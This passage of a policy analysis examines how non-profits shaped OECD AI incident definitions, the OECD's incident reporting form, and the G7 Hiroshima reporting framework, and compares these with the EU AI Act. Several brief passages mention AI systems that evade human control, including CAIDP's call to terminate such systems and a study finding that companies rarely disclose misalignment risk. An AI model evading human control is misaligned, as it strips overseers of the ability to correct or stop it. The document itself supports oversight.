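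Two other non-profits made contributions that are easier to identify. Kevin Paeth of UL Research Institutes, an American safety-science organisation, did "initial research, stocktaking and drafting" for the definitions paper. The credit is unusually specific for an outsider, but Perset and Aranda led the drafting, and we can't tell how much of Paeth's text survived. Sean McGregor represented the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database. Neither organisation focuses on advanced AI, so neither counts as an AI safety organisation here.

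### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also defines more severe categories.

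| What happens | OECD term |
|---|---|
| An AI system recommends a fatal dose, but a nurse notices | Serious AI hazard |
| A patient takes a wrong dose and falls ill | AI incident |
| A patient takes a wrong dose and dies | Serious AI incident |
| The same fault in many hospitals overwhelms a region's health services | AI disaster |

Experts still disagree about whether near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, should count as incidents. The OECD treats them as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, in line with safety research in other fields. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harms".

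Whether a near miss is called an incident or a hazard matters little on a form that covers both, but it could matter a lot in law. If a government copied only the OECD's definition of an incident into a reporting duty, companies would not have to report a model that almost caused a disaster. AI safety organisations have good reason to object, since a near miss may be the only warning before a catastrophe. But the OECD's definition of a hazard is very broad and can include elements of a system's design or training, so a duty to report every hazard would give regulators more reports than they could handle.

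Experts also disagree about whether misuse counts as an AI incident. Some would count only accidents and malfunctions, which would exclude a fraudster's deepfake because the software worked as intended. The OECD includes both intentional and unintentional misuse. This suits safety organisations, many of which worry about people using AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

Diffuse harm is harder to treat as an incident. Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one, and they list communities among the possible victims. But they do not settle whether, for instance, rapid job losses count when the AI systems replacing the workers are functioning normally. Even if they do count, a form with fields for a title and a severity level is a poor way to record them.

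The OECD took many of its ideas from the EU. Perset and Aranda based their definitions partly on the wording that the EU was considering for serious incidents in its AI Act, and three Commission officials, including a co-chair of the group, gave them feedback. A non-profit that wanted to influence the definition of a serious incident, unlike that of an AI system, would probably have done better to persuade the EU and let the OECD follow.

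More than a year after the DPC approved the OECD's definitions, the 2025 paper on incident reporting found that no consensus definition had emerged. The OECD had allowed for differences by calling its definitions preliminary and letting each country decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

### A non-profit's database as a source

To design the reporting form, the Secretariat compared four sources: the OECD's own framework for classifying AI systems, portal on product recalls and AI Incidents Monitor, and the external AI Incident Database. Together they supplied 88 possible items of information, called criteria.

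The Secretariat kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country and the people affected, and added 19 that it considered important for other reasons. The non-profit's database was influential, but the OECD chose a method that favoured its own earlier work, because a criterion had to appear in at least two of the three OECD sources to qualify automatically and did not have to appear in the database.

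The seven mandatory items are:

- a title;
- a description;
- the AI system's role in the incident;
- information about the person reporting it;
- supporting material;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

The names of the AI system and the company that developed or deployed it are optional. This makes sense for a victim or journalist who may not know which model was involved. But a regulator who receives five reports about unnamed chatbots cannot tell whether they involve the same system. Perset and colleagues expect some reporting schemes to make more items mandatory, and a safety organisation advising a government could usefully propose these two first.

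The AI Incidents Monitor relies on news reports, whereas people review each incident before it enters the non-profit's database. The monthly number of incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Some of this increase may be due to more press coverage of AI, and the OECD acknowledges that public reports probably cover only a small share of incidents. A dangerous failure inside an AI company would not appear in the Monitor unless a journalist heard about it.

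Perset and colleagues proposed letting anyone submit incidents to the monitor, and said the AI Incident Database's experience with submissions and vetting could help. The two organisations already collaborate. In August 2025, McGregor and a co-author wrote on the OECD blog about how common incident reporting could help with cybersecurity.

### From a workshop in Paris to a session in London

The Future Society moved from advising the incidents group to organising its own discussions. On 14 November 2025 it helped to run an expert workshop on AI incidents in Paris with GPAI and the OECD. Less than three weeks later, it built on the workshop at a closed session of its Athens Roundtable, held in London. Thirty-six experts from 12 countries took part, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies.

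The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* sets out ideas that drew notable support at the session, though not consensus. The main proposal on reporting was to make it compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over definitions, because governments could learn from near misses without requiring a report on each one. However, they would depend on companies to volunteer information that might embarrass them.

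Under other recommendations, companies would rehearse their response to a serious incident, as airlines and nuclear operators do, and set triggers that automatically halt a system. They would also document how they use their most powerful models internally, since dangerous behaviour may first appear during internal use. Governments would protect whistleblowers and allow competitors to share safety information without breaching competition law.

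Some participants argued that companies should have to identify plausible incidents before releasing a system, because some harms are irreversible. Others replied that such rules would be speculative and burdensome, and that governments should build capacity as evidence of real incidents accumulates. Incentives were also a problem, because heavy penalties discourage companies from admitting failures, but a purely voluntary system will miss many of the most serious failures.

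The Future Society recommended that international institutions provide guidance on using the OECD's common reporting framework, secure channels for cross-border incidents, and shared collections of incidents. It also suggested that regulators classify failures with a taxonomy that the AI Incident Database uses. Another of its proposals, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had also recommended, was a trusted intermediary through which companies and governments could share information about AI threats.

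It is unclear whether any of this changed later OECD work. OECD staff took part in the session and heard the proposals directly, but the reporting framework was already a year old, and some of the recommendations closely resembled the OECD's existing plans. In their March 2025 paper, for example, Perset and colleagues had already called for cooperation with standards bodies and for testing by national authorities. Future OECD guidance on the framework would not, by itself, show that the workshop or the London session caused it.

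### How the G7's reporting framework came about

In October 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The code has 11 actions, such as identifying risks, securing systems and reporting publicly on their limitations. In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD created a questionnaire for companies, and the completed reports are published online.

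The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire. SaferAI was the only AI safety organisation among them, and The Future Society was not listed. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the other two were a German AI research centre and a French testing laboratory.

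The OECD says on the same page that it worked with "all stakeholder communities", but its *G7 reporting framework* uses the phrase "informed by leading AI developers", which describes the task force much better. The imbalance may have had good reasons, since companies had to be willing to answer the questions. But it left one small non-profit to represent the public's interest in having awkward questions asked, among 14 participants who would have to answer them.

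The OECD tested a draft between July and September 2024. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports 20 participating organisations from ten countries, including developers, research institutions and firms that audit AI. SaferAI probably did not take part, because it is French and France is not one of the ten countries. Civil society experts commented on the draft before the pilot, but the G7's account does not name them or describe any change made in response.

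After the launch in February 2025, the non-profits SaferAI and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) joined a "Partners' Community" that supports the code. Most of the members listed in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* are companies. CAIDP still criticised the voluntary approach. In June 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law and require the termination of AI systems that evade human control. Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, had made a similar request to the OECD in 2018.

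### Who has reported, and how well

According to CAIDP, 25 organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026. More have since submitted reports under a revised questionnaire, and the OECD started to analyse these in *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*. The figure of 25 is therefore a minimum for late 2026, but it is still small for a scheme that 66 countries and regions support.

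For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed practitioners and civil society representatives. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. The participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a Korean preparatory school. Meta and Mistral AI had helped design the questionnaire but had not submitted reports. Fewer than half of the task force's members had done so.

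The reviewers found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. They described how they tested their models but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Some answered mainly with links to their own websites, which they can change at any time. Readers also struggled to compare the reports because some companies described particular models and others described their general policies.

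The problem lay partly in the questions, because many of the 39 asked whether an organisation did something, which made it easy to answer yes without explaining how. For instance, a company could confirm that it had a privacy policy but say little about how it kept personal details out of its training data. Bogen and colleagues recommended more specific questions, including whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who has authority to decide in high-risk situations. They also wanted companies to state which parts of their reports an independent auditor had checked.

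The reviewers' criticism of the answers is more convincing because they knew the OECD well and saw potential in the framework. Elham Tabassi had co-chaired the incidents group, and Karen Kornbluh is a former American ambassador to the OECD. The reviewers found that writing a report could help a company clarify responsibilities and notice gaps in its own procedures.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) more bluntly called the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Their study suggests that AI developers often leave out misalignment when they can choose which risks to discuss. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 85% of those developing general-purpose AI acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample omitted several leading developers because they were unlisted,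 but the gap still supports the researchers' proposal that every company should report on a standard set of risks.

The OECD has since revised the questionnaire. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says that version 2.0 draws on stakeholder feedback and a pilot, and that it is open to a wider range of organisations that develop, provide or deploy advanced AI. G7 ministers had also asked in December 2025 for reports that were easier to understand. Wider participation may make the scheme more representative, but it will not make the largest developers' answers more precise.

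Outsiders could add some of the missing scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* proposes a council of different stakeholders to assess the reports and turn them into advice for governments. Bogen and colleagues suggest that civil society could find a way to recognise companies that report well. A non-profit could start doing this without a seat at the OECD, since the reports are public, but it would probably meet resistance. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring the reports, some of the people they consulted objected.

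### How the tools compare with EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them, and sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

| | OECD incident framework | Hiroshima framework | EU AI Act |
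|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Organisations that develop, provide or deploy advanced AI | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Subject | A particular incident or hazard | General practices for managing risk | A particular serious incident |
| Near misses | Covered as hazards | No need to disclose any | No duty to report |
| Legal duty | Only if a country creates one | None | Yes |
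| Who receives the report | Whoever runs the scheme | The OECD, which publishes it | Public authorities |

The OECD's incident framework covers much more than the EU AI Act's reporting rules. It accepts reports from victims and non-profits, and it includes near misses and minor harm. Its definition of a serious incident also mentions harm to communities, unlike the Act's. But a company can legally withhold a failure from the OECD, whereas withholding one that meets the Act's definition would break the law in the EU.

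The Hiroshima framework is the least useful of the three for learning about failures, because a company can describe an excellent procedure for handling incidents without revealing whether it has had any. Its advantage is that anyone can read the reports, while incident reports under the Act go to officials. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the Hiroshima framework and the EU's instruments as complementary, which is fair as long as nobody treats a published report as a substitute for the legal duty to report incidents.

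### Is influence easier to trace in a tool?

A non-profit's influence is easier to trace in the incident framework than in the AI Principles. The public can see that the AI Incident Database was one of the framework's four sources and how the Secretariat chose among their criteria, but cannot trace where the Principles' sentence on overriding AI systems came from. This is partly because the designers of a form have to explain where its fields came from, while governments do not have to explain who suggested a sentence they negotiated.

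However, an organisation's technical contribution cannot always be identified. SaferAI helped to develop the Hiroshima questionnaire, but the public record does not link SaferAI to any of the 39 questions. The Future Society's experts spent many months in the incidents group, and the OECD credits them only in a list of names. The Responsible AI Collaborative had an advantage over both because, before the drafting began, it had published work that the Secretariat could cite and compare.

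Traceable influence can also be quite small. The database helped to shape a voluntary form, but a single word of untraceable origin in the definition of an AI system may have had more effect through EU law. A non-profit that has to show its funders results might still prefer the influence it can trace. If so, it should publish its taxonomy or test early. The Secretariat reviewed more than 30 existing frameworks and standards before it settled its definitions of incidents and hazards, and a method published a year later would have missed that review.
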